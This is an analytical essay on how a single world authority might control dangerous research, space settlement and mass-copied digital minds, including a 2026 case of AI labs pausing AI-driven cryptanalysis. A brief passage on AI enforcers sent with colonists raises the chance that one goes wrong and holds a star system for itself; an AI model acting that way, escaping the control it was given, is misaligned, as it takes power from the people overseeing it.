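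The article appeared in November 1979 and seems to have done little harm, because a bomb still requires material that is very hard to make. Secrecy would matter far more, and be harder to keep, if knowledge were the only obstacle. In Bostrom's story of the easily made nuclear bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. He cannot persuade them without giving a reason, and giving it would spread the secret. A government ban has the same weakness, because physics students who have lost their field speculate about why, and eventually some of them work it out.

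### What 99% accuracy means

Whichever design a singleton used, it would make mistakes. Suppose researchers start 10,000 new lines of research a year, and one of these would lead to a catastrophe. The singleton has a test that stops 99% of dangerous lines and passes 99% of harmless ones. The test would stop about 100 of the 9,999 harmless lines, or roughly 100 for each dangerous line it stops. A scientist whose project was stopped could therefore truthfully say that it was probably safe.

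The ratio gets worse if dangerous lines are rarer. If only one appears in a century, the test stops about 10,000 harmless lines for that one dangerous line. The public would see a long series of pointless bans and might never see evidence of the catastrophe the authority had prevented.

The errors that stop 1% of research would probably cluster in fields that look dangerous. If all 100 fell among 500 harmless lines of research on pathogens, the authority would stop a fifth of that field's harmless work each year. If it repeated the test annually and each result were independent, a five-year project would have only about a one-in-three chance of finishing. Able students would choose other subjects, leaving fewer people who knew how to make vaccines.

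The same test would also miss too many dangerous lines. If one appears each year and the test has a 1% chance of missing it, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is almost 40%. To reduce this to 1%, the authority could miss no more than about one dangerous line in 5,000.

Authorities can usually miss fewer dangerous lines by stopping more harmless ones. A strict test might stop 5% of harmless lines and miss 0.1% of dangerous ones, while a lenient test might stop 0.1% of harmless lines and miss 10% of dangerous ones. The strict test would stop about 490 more harmless lines each year and prevent about one more catastrophe every ten years. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the strict test seems obviously better, but by the same reasoning an even stricter test would be better, and the safest policy would be to stop all 10,000 lines.

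This reasoning leaves out the defences that some of the stopped harmless research might have produced. In the example, the strict test prevents one extra catastrophe for roughly every 5,000 extra harmless lines of research it stops. If more than one in 5,000 of those lines would have prevented a different catastrophe, for example by leading to a fast vaccine or a way to detect rogue AI, the strict test makes the world less safe. Nobody knows the true proportion, and an authority judged only by the disasters it fails to prevent would have little reason to find out.

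### Looking inside the urn

Better knowledge of where dangers lie would improve these odds. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, notes that Bostrom's urn makes discovery look essentially random, with nothing known about a ball before it is drawn. He thinks this suits a thought experiment but is a crude model of the real world. Technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the dangerous branches before anybody reaches them.

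Ćirković presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a refutation. Bostrom had described a general policy of giving up technologies as exceedingly unpromising. Ćirković compares this to a driver who knows nothing about engines and concludes that nobody can repair a car with thousands of parts. A good mechanic needs to know what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, but not every part in detail. The urn also doesn't fully capture Bostrom's view, since he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which requires some ability to tell them apart.

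Suppose a map narrowed the search from 10,000 lines to 100, including the dangerous one. The 99% test would then stop about one harmless line for each dangerous one, instead of 100. But if there were a 10% chance that the map had left out the dangerous line, the authority would miss about 11% of catastrophes instead of 1%.

A map of possible technologies could easily leave something out. Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to chart, and that an unpredicted invention is likely to have only indirect links to existing knowledge. He answers that experts have often declared feasible things impossible, as Orville Wright did when he said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems to trust the map too much, because the experts who wrongly rule things out would also have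 to draw it.

The history of the atomic bomb partly supports each side. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard read a report of his remarks and soon thought of the chain reaction, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. A map drawn in 1934 could therefore have marked the dangerous branch, but it could not have shown whether a bomb would need kilograms of rare material or just metal, glass and a battery. To find that out, physicists had to do much of the dangerous research.

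A good map of dangerous technologies would itself be dangerous, since a terrorist could use it to decide where to look. The authority would be tempted to keep the map secret, and if it did, outsiders could not check it for mistakes.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Ćirković also suggests that totalitarianism has radicalized many of them. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how common this is. Still, an authority that ended a hundred harmless projects a year would give skilled scientists a grievance, and they might know how to build the weapons it feared.

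### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 American officials had to judge a line of research while it was still under way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, openly described AI-found attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

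The government wanted companies to limit their research as well as what they published. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters's sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

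This arrangement resembles the born-secret rule, but no statute or published criterion defines the forbidden work. A researcher who thinks the pause is a mistake has no obvious place to appeal, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. VandeHei says the administration has also quietly rejected or pulled back several AI models, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot estimate how often such a regime's decisions are wrong.

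Officials described the danger in different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes an NSA notice of 2 December that called the discoveries "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but slow, but someone who read only one would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

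The NSA also has an interest in the answer, because an agency that reads foreign messages may gain from a weakness that stays secret, while banks and hospitals gain from repairing it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can say. But VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an encryption crisis. People who know enough to judge a danger have often spent their careers exploiting it, so a singleton would probably struggle to recruit judges who were both expert and neutral.

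Soghoian describes how, despite the secrecy, the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves. Like Bostrom's physics students, he worked from what was restricted. The government could have prevented this only by giving less useful advice to the people it wanted to protect.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research, though she accepts caution about disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to repair systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder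 of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

Judging from history, secrets of this kind last for a while and then fail. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, secretly devised the method now called RSA, and three researchers at MIT published it independently in 1977. By 1974 IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and strengthened the new American encryption standard against it. Academics published the technique about sixteen years later. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can maintain "a monopoly over math". That seems right in the long run, but sixteen years would be ample time to replace a weak code. AI may make such delays much shorter, since Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within months.

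One of the Reuters sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory worked on the same problems throughout, American companies would have lost about two-thirds of their lead. But a pause also leaves less work for China to steal, which intelligence officials feared it might do.

Goldwasser's case is strongest for cryptography because a remedy exists. The new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, so early knowledge of a weakness lets defenders switch before attackers find it. With a pathogen that nobody could treat, more research might reveal the danger without providing a defence, and slowing discovery would make more sense. The United States cannot stop foreign researchers, which limits what a pause can achieve but also means that somebody abroad may expose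 an American mistake. A singleton could enforce the ban everywhere, and then nobody would do the research that might show the ban to be wrong.

### Narrowing the power

A singleton could combine a criterion with a list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The criterion would limit the singleton's power, perhaps to materials, devices and instructions that could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people and against which no adequate defence exists. That would exclude ideologies and, probably, most cryptography. Apart from short emergency stops, the singleton could search for and ban only items on a public list. It could add an item at once, avoiding a repeat of the eleven-year delay over Novichoks, but the entry would lapse unless a separate body confirmed it.

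That second review would remove most false alarms. If it were also 99% accurate and made its errors independently of the first, the number of harmless lines stopped each year would fall from 100 to one. The chance of missing a dangerous line would rise from 1% to about 2%, which would matter over many decades. Keeping the emergency stop in force during the review would at least prevent the delay from causing a disaster. The reviewers would also need their own staff and evidence, because a panel that relied on the authority's experts would tend to repeat those experts' mistakes.

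When the evidence for banning a technology is secret, somebody who can see it needs to argue against the ban. In some British security cases, a lawyer with clearance, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for a person whom the court has excluded. The advocate usually cannot discuss that evidence with the person, which makes it hard to answer technical claims. A singleton could appoint scientists as advocates. It could also bar any agency that would benefit from a discovery, as a code-breaking agency might, from deciding whether others may pursue it.

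Expiry dates and appeals are not enough if renewal becomes routine. American law lets the government order a patent application kept secret for a year at a time, and the inventor may appeal and claim compensation. Yet more than 5,000 such orders are in force, and agencies have renewed some for decades. A singleton could make each renewal harder than the last, for instance by requiring a larger majority of reviewers, unless new evidence made the danger look worse.

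The authority could also publish how many projects it stopped and how many it later released, without describing them, and compensate the researchers who lost their work. If it paid $2 million per project, a hundred mistaken stops a year would cost $200 million, which a world authority could easily afford. The payments would also give it a reason to look for its mistakes.

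## Why space settlement is hard to leave uncontrolled

A singleton that judged every new technology correctly could still lose its position if some of its subjects moved into space. Bostrom points out that a world government with independent colonies within reach is not a singleton. A minimal singleton would prefer to leave settlers alone, as it does towns and churches, but it has three separate reasons not to.

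Space colonies might become rival powers. A colony that captured a millionth of its star's light would have about 2,000 times as much energy as the whole Earth receives from the Sun. Nearly everything humanity could ever own is in space, so early claims might also settle who owns most of it. Settlers racing one another might waste much of what they reach. These dangers can occur separately. A colony of pacifist monks would threaten nobody, so a singleton that cared only about its own safety could let them go, but they could still occupy a galaxy that other people wanted.

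### Hanson's colonization race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space. In the model, small ships called seeds fly to "oases", such as stars, where they grow colonies that launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Colonists choose how long to grow before launching seeds, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how much to protect each one from dust and cosmic rays. Growing for longer lets a colony launch more seeds but delays the next generation. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to build and launch, so a colony can send fewer of them.

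If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, the colony can expect N/A surviving offspring. If each generation covers a distance x in a time T, including growth and flight, the lineage advances at a speed of x/T. Hanson shows that the colonists at the front will eventually be those who maximize x/T while keeping N/A at 1. If the leaders had two surviving offspring each, some of them could launch earlier, have only one, and pull ahead.

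For example, suppose that one lineage grows for 60 years at each star before sending seeds to the next, and another grows for 30. Both send their seeds 20 light years at half the speed of light. The flight takes 40 years, so each step takes the patient lineage 100 years and the hasty one 70. The patient lineage reaches stars 280 light years away after 1,400 years, 420 years after the hasty one. Even if most colonists dislike haste, a few independent ones who practise it will settle the frontier first.

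If each colony launches a thousand seeds and one survives, the resources that went into the other 999 are wasted. Colonists would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher, because tougher seeds are much more likely to survive. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, doubling the seeds' ability to penetrate would raise the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again would raise them to one in a thousand.

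The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because Hanson predicts that vast resources would lie unused behind the frontier. Stragglers would hurry after it and ignore anything slow to extract. Later settlers could presumably use what was left, unless somebody still claimed it. Colonists who love music could also race as hard as anyone and postpone concerts until the frontier had passed, though their descendants would have to keep valuing music for many generations.

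Hanson (2008) wrote that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could coordinate them, but it would have to act before the settlers scattered.

### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and planets, by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Each state is responsible for what its citizens and companies do there, and must authorize and continually supervise private missions. It keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and the people aboard. States may not put nuclear weapons in orbit. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* traces this treaty and four later ones to the Cold War, when negotiators wanted to stop any country from gaining an outsized strategic advantage.

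The treaty's rule against appropriation doesn't settle who may use up resources. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they mine from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. If the treaty permits this, a company could consume an entire asteroid without owning it. That is close to the condition that drives Hanson's race. To prevent a race, an authority would have to decide who may use what, which is a much more political task than banning ownership.

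State responsibility works while the state can supervise. An American rocket company needs a federal licence, and officials can visit its launch pad. If Americans settled another star and stopped answering messages, the United States would still be responsible for them but could do very little to supervise them. A state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) describes the treaty as aspirational but weak, and notes that the United States has recently withdrawn abruptly from other longstanding agreements.

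### How cheaply settlers could leave

A treaty is easier to maintain while only a few governments and companies can launch anything into space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that this will not last. They imagine automated factories on Mercury that turn the planet into mirrors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels takes the whole planet apart in 31 years. The mirrors then power electromagnetic launchers that fire self-copying probes at other galaxies, so the probes need rockets only for braking.

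| Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times assume the part that lands and copies itself weighs only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable, because small changes to either greatly increase the resources needed.

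For a singleton, the energy needed for a single launch matters more. Launching one fusion probe takes about as much energy as the world now uses in three years, so nobody could launch one secretly today. But a group that owned a millionth of the mirrors could launch one every 14 seconds. Religious sects, oppressed minorities and criminals might all want to leave, and the singleton would have to watch every such group that had a launcher.

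Long flights also weaken Hanson's argument about waste. Crossing to a distant galaxy takes longer than crossing to a near one but uses hardly any more resources, so settlers need not hop from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three stages would be enough to reach everything. Selection would then have few generations to act on, and a central authority might keep its settlers' aims the same throughout. But *Space races*, a later paper on the same model, notes that the original plan did not try to maximize speed, so competing settlers might adopt different strategies.

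Flights that need few resources make escape easier, however. The universe is expanding, so a fugitive who left fast enough for a distant galaxy could get beyond the reach of any pursuer. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a dominant group could best prevent escape by being first to place "police probes" in most of the reachable universe. Even a singleton that wanted to leave the universe untouched would have to send these probes out first, though they might do nothing except wait.

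### What delay does to enforcement

A radio signal takes about 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on where the planets are. Even if a Martian colony doubled its capability every year, that capability would grow by less than 0.01% while Earth waited for a reply. Inspectors might need seven months to get there, and the colony's capability would grow by half in that time. These delays are inconvenient, but empires have governed provinces despite longer ones.

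The nearest star is about 4.25 light years away, so a message and its reply take 8.5 years. A capability that doubles yearly grows about 360-fold in that time. If Earth sees a colony there begin to build a forbidden weapon and at once sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet arrives 12.75 years after the work began, because the news takes 4.25 years to reach Earth and the trip takes 8.5. By then the colony is nearly 7,000 times as capable as when it began. The solar system may have grown as fast, and could radio better designs to the fleet, but it could not send more ships in time. A singleton that started with a 1,000-to-1 lead over the colony could therefore still lose.

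The growth rate matters as much as the distance. At 3% a year, a colony would grow by less than a third in 8.5 years and would take two centuries to grow 360-fold. No colony can double every year forever, because it will eventually use all of its star's light and run out of things to invent. Delay is therefore most dangerous while technology is still improving quickly.

Pursuit is difficult too. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson called settlers who slip ahead of a regulated wave "sooners", after the people who sneaked into Oklahoma before the government opened it to settlement in 1889. American courts could still take land from the Oklahoma sooners, but in Hanson's model the cost of catching sooners in space grows roughly exponentially with their lead. If a fugitive ship left at 80% of the speed of light and a pursuer followed ten years later at 99%, the pursuer would need 42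 years to catch up, and the fugitives could reach any star within about 40 light years before then.

### Forbidding, escorting or binding settlers

A singleton could ban interstellar travel. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, wants a ban until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. The ban need not cover every ship. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light takes 425 years to reach the nearest star, so an official ship that left 400 years later at half the speed of light would get there first. Stone thinks a later mission could probably catch up with slow early settlers and persuade them to accept common rules. The singleton could therefore concentrate on controlling launchers powerful enough to send ships too fast to overtake.

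A temporary ban on space settlement would sacrifice little. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that each year of waiting puts roughly one of the four billion reachable galaxies beyond reach, so a thousand years of discussion would forfeit about one galaxy in four million. The greater danger is that the ban might never end. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would have the watchman stop premature settlers, but its designer has no detailed plan for opening space later. One commenter points out that if negotiations on Earth fail, everybody can keep the property they have. There is no such fallback for unclaimed stars, so the powers might have to agree on one before they created the watchman.

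The singleton could instead put an enforcer, probably an AI, on every ship. It would see violations as they happened and could act without waiting for Earth. But it would have to stay ahead of the growing colony, just as a singleton on Earth must stay ahead of its rivals. The enforcers could not consult one another in time, so they would form a single agency only if they all kept the same aims. If a singleton sent out a million of them, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would go wrong and have a star system to itself.

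Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a single decision-maker could set the programming of such probes and make it unchangeable. This would prevent drift but would also preserve mistakes. Even if enforcers accepted amendments, settlers 1,000 light years away would live under a rule for at least 1,000 years after its repeal.

The least intrusive response is to bind settlers before they leave, through a constitution, a contract or careful selection. The Massachusetts Bay Company received a royal charter in 1629, and its leaders took the document with them to New England the next year. When the king's council demanded its return in 1634, the colonists made excuses and began building fortifications. The Crown did not manage to revoke the charter until 1684, even though the ocean crossing took only a couple of months.

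Settlers would keep their promises longer if they had a reason to. They might want the designs for Earth's inventions, which Earth could send by radio, or good relations with other colonies that kept the same promises. Such an arrangement would resemble the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton. But if one colony could do enormous damage, it would not be enough for almost every colony to follow the code.

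### The case for staying home

In *Dark skies* (2020), Deudney argues that people should give up colonizing space, at least for the foreseeable future. He thinks that long-range missiles, which travel through space to reach their targets, have made a catastrophic nuclear war more likely. Colonies would add other dangers, such as asteroids deliberately steered towards the Earth. Settlers on different worlds would grow apart, perhaps into different species, and might come to see one another as enemies. The Earth might then centralize its government for defence, which would defeat the mutual restraint among states that Deudney favours.

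This reverses the usual argument that settling a second planet would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. A self-sufficient Mars would help if an engineered plague killed everyone on Earth, but not if the main danger became war with Mars. *Book review* (2023), by a blogger who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, praises the book's scholarship but finds little support for the prediction that Deudney's policies would turn out better. That complaint seems fair, since humanity would also face risks if it stayed on one planet, and would have to maintain its restraint for a very long time.

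Stone's objection concerns dangers that could cross a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone gives it a 50% chance of being physically possible. Another is self-copying machines that hunt down civilizations. More settlements offer protection against an asteroid, but they create more places where somebody might start one of these disasters. If 100 billion systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of doing so, the risk would be about 10% a century and 63% over a thousand years.

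To prevent this, Stone thinks, a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to disaster, watch for all of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. Stone says some of these requirements come close to describing God. A government that met them all would not be a minimal singleton, even though its only function would be to prevent extinction.

Much depends on whether such weapons are possible. In a reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader argues that a civilization with a swarm of collectors around a star would be nearly invulnerable unless our physics is badly wrong. Another notes that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually be too far apart for any single disaster to reach them all. Something would therefore survive, though most of what people valued might be lost.

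The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2018 that distant colonies would fear one another and that no common government could reassure them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls this view largely flawed and says the greater concern is that such arguments will delay or prevent settlement. Whether colonies would have reason to fear one another depends on how easily one could attack another.

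### Attack and defence at a distance

In a video recorded in March 2026, Wiblin describes how two civilizations, each using all the energy of its own galaxy, might fight across 2.5 million light years. Lasers could deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth in microseconds and would give no warning. But the attackers' aim would rely on information that was five million years old by the time the beam arrived, so they would miss anything that had moved unpredictably. Missiles at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards their targets, but the defenders might have up to 250,000 years of warning and would only need to nudge them off course. An invading fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years.

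Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would usually win, and that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This makes distant rivals less frightening, which weakens the case for controlling colonies. But it also means that a singleton could not dislodge settlers who broke its rules, so the first few million years of settlement might permanently fix who owns the universe. That strengthens the case for controlling who leaves.

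The defender's advantage shrinks at shorter range. A missile launched from the nearest star at 90% of the speed of light would reach Earth less than six months after the light from its launch. Earth cannot move out of the way, and astronomers on a planet orbiting that star could predict Earth's position very accurately. Wiblin agrees that a species living on one planet is highly vulnerable. Defence would become easier once people had spread across many moving habitats.

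Experts disagree about whether attackers have the advantage even in the space around the Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current technology favours attackers. Townsend (2020) considers this belief a misperception that drives states into a needless arms race in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*. If people cannot settle the question for satellites they have already built, a singleton should not be very confident about which side would have the advantage in a war between star systems.

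### How far control must reach

| Assumption | What the singleton must control |
|---|---|
| Attackers win even between stars | Every settlement, for as long as it could build the weapons, with an enforcer on the spot |
| Defenders win once they have spread out | Fast departures and nearby colonies until the singleton's own people have spread out |
| Defenders win from the start | Nothing beyond its own territory for safety; departures, if it cares about ownership or waste |
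| One settlement could start a disaster that nobody can stop | Every place with the means to start it, permanently |

A singleton that did not know which assumption was true could start by restricting fast departures, because it can release a ship later but may never be able to recall one that has left. Settlement within the solar system could go ahead under ordinary inspection, since messages there take hours at most, but anyone able to move asteroids would need close supervision.

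The singleton could lift the ban in stages as physicists learned whether unstoppable weapons were possible. It could let settlers go unescorted once physicists had ruled such weapons out, its own people had spread far enough to survive an attack, and everyone had agreed on how to divide the stars. If physicists found that one laboratory could destroy a galaxy, the singleton would have to send an enforcer with every ship or keep the ban.

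## Copying and reproduction of digital minds

Digital minds can copy themselves, so they might become a rival power without leaving the Earth, and sooner than settlers in another star system, who would need years to travel there and grow strong. Human parents need nine months to produce a baby and about twenty years to raise a worker, who may share neither their skills nor their opinions, whereas a copied mind starts with all the memories, skills and loyalties of the original. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the main limit on such copying is hardware, and people can build more of it quickly as long as the copies earn enough to pay for it.

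### How fast copies could multiply

If a digital mind and all its copies each make one copy a month, there will be about 8.6 billion of them after 33 doublings, or two years and nine months. That is more than the number of people now alive. The human population most recently doubled, from four billion to eight billion, in 48 years. At that rate, 33 doublings would take almost 1,600 years.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy run by *ems*, computer models of particular human brains. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that this economy would double about once a month, compared with once every 15 years now, because factories could turn out workers as fast as needed.

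Computing capacity currently grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and at that pace 33 doublings would take almost 25 years. But a population of digital minds need not start with a single mind. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier AI models, or billions based on efficient open models. People disagree about whether such agents have minds that matter morally. If digital minds needed similar hardware and 33 million of them were already running, eight more doublings would bring their number above eight billion.

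Copying a mind onto an idle computer might take only minutes, so the monthly rate applies to building hardware. Someone who had stockpiled a million suitable computers could create a million soldiers almost at once.

Growth this fast cannot last. If each mind used a kilowatt, somewhat more than an H100 chip uses, 8.6 billion of them would need about two and a half times as much electricity as the world now generates. After fifteen more doublings, they would need more energy than the Earth receives from the sun. Slower copying would only delay reaching these limits.

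### An army of one mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations that would each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its leaders could save the state of one mind, test its loyalty exhaustively and start as many copies as they needed. They would delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a new one from the same saved state, so that experience could not change its loyalties. Billions of these copies could staff an army, police force and civil service that never disagreed with one another.

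Deterrence might fail against a superorganism. Shulman imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would find this terrible, but a superorganism might regard it as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, because it could replace the dead once it had built new hardware. If the survivors doubled every month, they would return to their original numbers in less than four months.

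Criminal law has a similar difficulty, since prison does not deter a copy that expects to be deleted the same day. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that punishments might have to target the goals of the whole group of copies, or the people who created the group. They add that a group spread across several countries could survive any one government's actions against it.

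Such a population could arise without anyone planning it. An employer could save a worker who was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, so workers who accepted deletion would outcompete those who did not. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, who work constantly and never complain. If employers did this, ordinary hiring could produce millions of very obedient minds, and somebody might later give them weapons.

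In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is sceptical of superorganisms. He notes that the cells of a body or the members of a team may be very loyal, but that species and nations share values much less closely. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and a group that keeps resetting them loses what they have learned. He thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from cooperation more efficiently. These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would run the whole economy, but an army does not need to be as inventive as an economy. A government could staff its army with copies of one mind while civilian workers remained as diverse as before.

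Such an army would be vulnerable to an enemy that stole one copy, experimented on it until some deception worked, and then used that deception on all the others.

A ban on mass copying would have to be global to solve the security problem. If one country banned it while a neighbour's economy doubled every month, the neighbour would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. Shulman expects that other countries would then drop their bans or come under the neighbour's influence, unless a singleton prevented it. The singleton would also have to act quickly, and yearly inspections would come far too late. If it started ten times as strong as the neighbour, needed to stay three times as strong to be safe, and did not grow, it would lose its safe lead in less than eight weeks.

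### Manufactured votes and welfare claims

In a democracy with 50 million voters, if a politician and all his copies each made one new copy a month, they would have a majority after 26 months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. A commenter on a LessWrong thread, *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, objects that giving every copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying, while withholding votes could disenfranchise most of the population.

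Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. If Ana makes 999 copies, each of the thousand Anas has a thousandth of a vote. This removes the political reward for copying, but it will look unfair a century later, when the Anas have different jobs, friends and opinions. Hanson prefers weighting votes by speed, though he says this would require intrusive monitoring. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as a thousand minds at human speed, and would cost about the same, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Nobody would gain by splitting into copies, but anyone who could afford more hardware could still buy more votes.

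Welfare payments create another incentive to make copies. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 50 million people, so each gets $20,000. If 950 million digital minds join them, each recipient gets only $1,000. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but most humans could not survive on it.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens do not receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more. That seems right, but it does not limit the total cost, because ten billion digital minds that each needed only $100 a year could still claim the whole trillion dollars.

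Countries could handle both problems locally, much as they now decide which immigrants may vote or claim benefits. A country that handled them badly would mostly harm its own people. The exception is a country with nuclear weapons or enormous data centres, where whoever manufactured a majority would also gain control of them.

### Fixed voting weights

A world body that gave countries votes in proportion to their population would reward them for copying digital minds. The first project to build human-level AI might become a world government, so Forethought proposes that each country behind it should have a fixed share of the votes. It rejects one vote per country, because about a hundred smaller countries would then each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Bigger countries would start with more votes, but no country could gain votes by growing,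 whether through digital copies or human babies from artificial wombs.

Forethought admits that fixed weights may become very disproportionate. Suppose two countries start with 100 million citizens and 100 votes each, and one grows to ten billion citizens. Each of its citizens then has a hundredth as much influence as a citizen of the other. England had a similar problem before 1832, when the nearly deserted borough of Old Sarum sent two members to Parliament and Manchester had none of its own.

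Forethought would make the first arrangement temporary and require members to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. This would let them correct members' weights, but it would also give them a reason to multiply before the deadline. They could agree in advance to ignore any growth since the founding, but then the weights would stay as disproportionate as before.

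### Wages that fall to running cost

If a digital accountant earns $10 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour, the computer's owner can make a large profit from each extra copy, so the number of accountants will grow. Their wages will fall and computer rents will rise until the two are almost equal. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among copies of a thousand scanned humans. He stresses that emulations who are poor in this sense need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. But humans who depended on wages could not compete with minds that live on so little.

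People with property might do very well. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that total wealth would rise, and preferred taxing uploads to delaying or segregating them. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes his suggestion that people who limited their own copying might turn their savings into "fabulous wealth" for a few descendants. The poorest would be minds from families that copied freely, and humans who had no savings when their jobs disappeared.

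Shulman and Bostrom think a tiny share of a digital economy could make every human rich. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, humans might be more than 90% as well off as if they had everything. One objection in the critique of their paper is that they do not explain this figure, though they presumably mean that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, which would take about 14 months at one doubling a month, 0.01% of it would equal today's entire world economy.

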